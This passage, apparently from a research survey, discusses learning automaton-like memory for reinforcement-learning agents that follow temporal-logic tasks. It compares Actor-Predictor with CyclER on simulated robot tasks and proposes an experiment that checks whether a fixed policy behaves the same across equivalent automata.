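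Their theorem gives a condition under which this can work. Suppose that, in any given environment state, the success probabilities of any two different automaton states differ by more than $4\varepsilon$, and that the predictor's error is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the predictions for two histories differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ if the histories lead to the same automaton state, and by more than $2\varepsilon$ if they lead to different ones, so the prediction identifies the automaton's state.

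The first assumption is strong because it rules out automata with redundant states, where two copies of a state have the same success probability. It also fails if the robot must go left in one automaton state and right in another but is equally likely to succeed from either. The hidden layer may still distinguish these two states because it contains more than one number, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

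A simple classifier recovered the automaton's state from the predictor's hidden state with more than 99% accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. In one of these tasks, the robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, respond to a third by visiting a fourth, and avoid a forbidden area and a moving robot. The average reward was 0.091 for Actor-Predictor, 0.072 for CyclER, which rewards progress along the automaton's cycles, and 0.057 for Voloshin and colleagues' method of reusing experience. CyclER's results varied by ±0.022 across five runs, which is more than the gap between its average and Actor-Predictor's. Actor-Predictor was also the slowest to converge.

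The methods in this comparison differ in algorithm as well as representation. The two baselines use PPO, shaped rewards and the automaton's state. Actor-Predictor uses GRPO, which scores each run relative to the others in its batch, and it gives extra weight to runs with high rewards.

The extra weight was decisive in a second experiment, where the agent had to complete one errand $n$ times and then another errand $n$ times. No finite automaton can express this task for every $n$. Four of five Actor-Predictor runs reached $n = 9$ and the fifth stopped at 1, for an average of 7.4. CyclER, with a 137-state automaton that counts to 15, reached 2. Without the extra weight, Actor-Predictor reached only 1, so its advantage over CyclER can't come from the learned representation alone.

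These results suggest that a policy doesn't need the automaton as an input if it can learn a suitable memory from experience. Training still requires a way to judge the runs, though. The robot tasks never end, so Brozovich and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each completed round and then start tracking the next one. Deciding what counts as a round is much like placing an automaton's accepting marks. Actor-Predictor trains identically with any two automata that signal success at the same moments, even if their states differ. If one signals only every second round, the rewards and labels change.

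The method also trains separately for each specification. When Brozovich and colleagues kept a predictor from one robot task and trained only a new actor on another, the average reward was 0.098, compared with 0.108 for training both from scratch. The learned memory can be useful for a related task, but the actor still needed training. An agent that must follow a new formula immediately needs the formula or its automaton as an instruction.

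### Testing agreement between equivalent automata

None of these comparisons tests one trained policy on several equivalent automata to see whether its behaviour stays the same. We can't infer this from the success rates above, because they average over different tasks, each with only one representation. Such a study may exist elsewhere.

The experiment would start with a trained policy whose weights stay fixed and a set of formulas not used in its training. Researchers would prepare several equivalent versions of each formula: rewritten formulas, automata from different translators, automata with redundant states, and automata that accept every second round. Software can check that all versions accept the same words.

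The researchers would need two measurements. First, they would replay the same recorded histories with each version and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to each action. For DeepLTL, they would also record which path it selects. This shows where the decisions diverge, before small differences lead the runs into different situations. Second, they would run full episodes from the same starting positions and compare success rates, using one reference automaton to score every version. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes roughly 700 episodes per version. Training time is not an obstacle, since *Jaxolotl* trains ten DeepLTL policies in 8.2 minutes, compared with 14 hours for the original code.

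The test also needs pairs of tasks that are not equivalent, such as the hammer and the wrench. A policy that ignores most of its instruction would make almost the same choices on equivalent versions, but it would also treat these two tasks alike. The researchers could then train a second policy on randomly chosen equivalent versions of each task. If its choices agree more often across versions and its success rate doesn't fall, the original disagreement came at least partly from too little variety in training.
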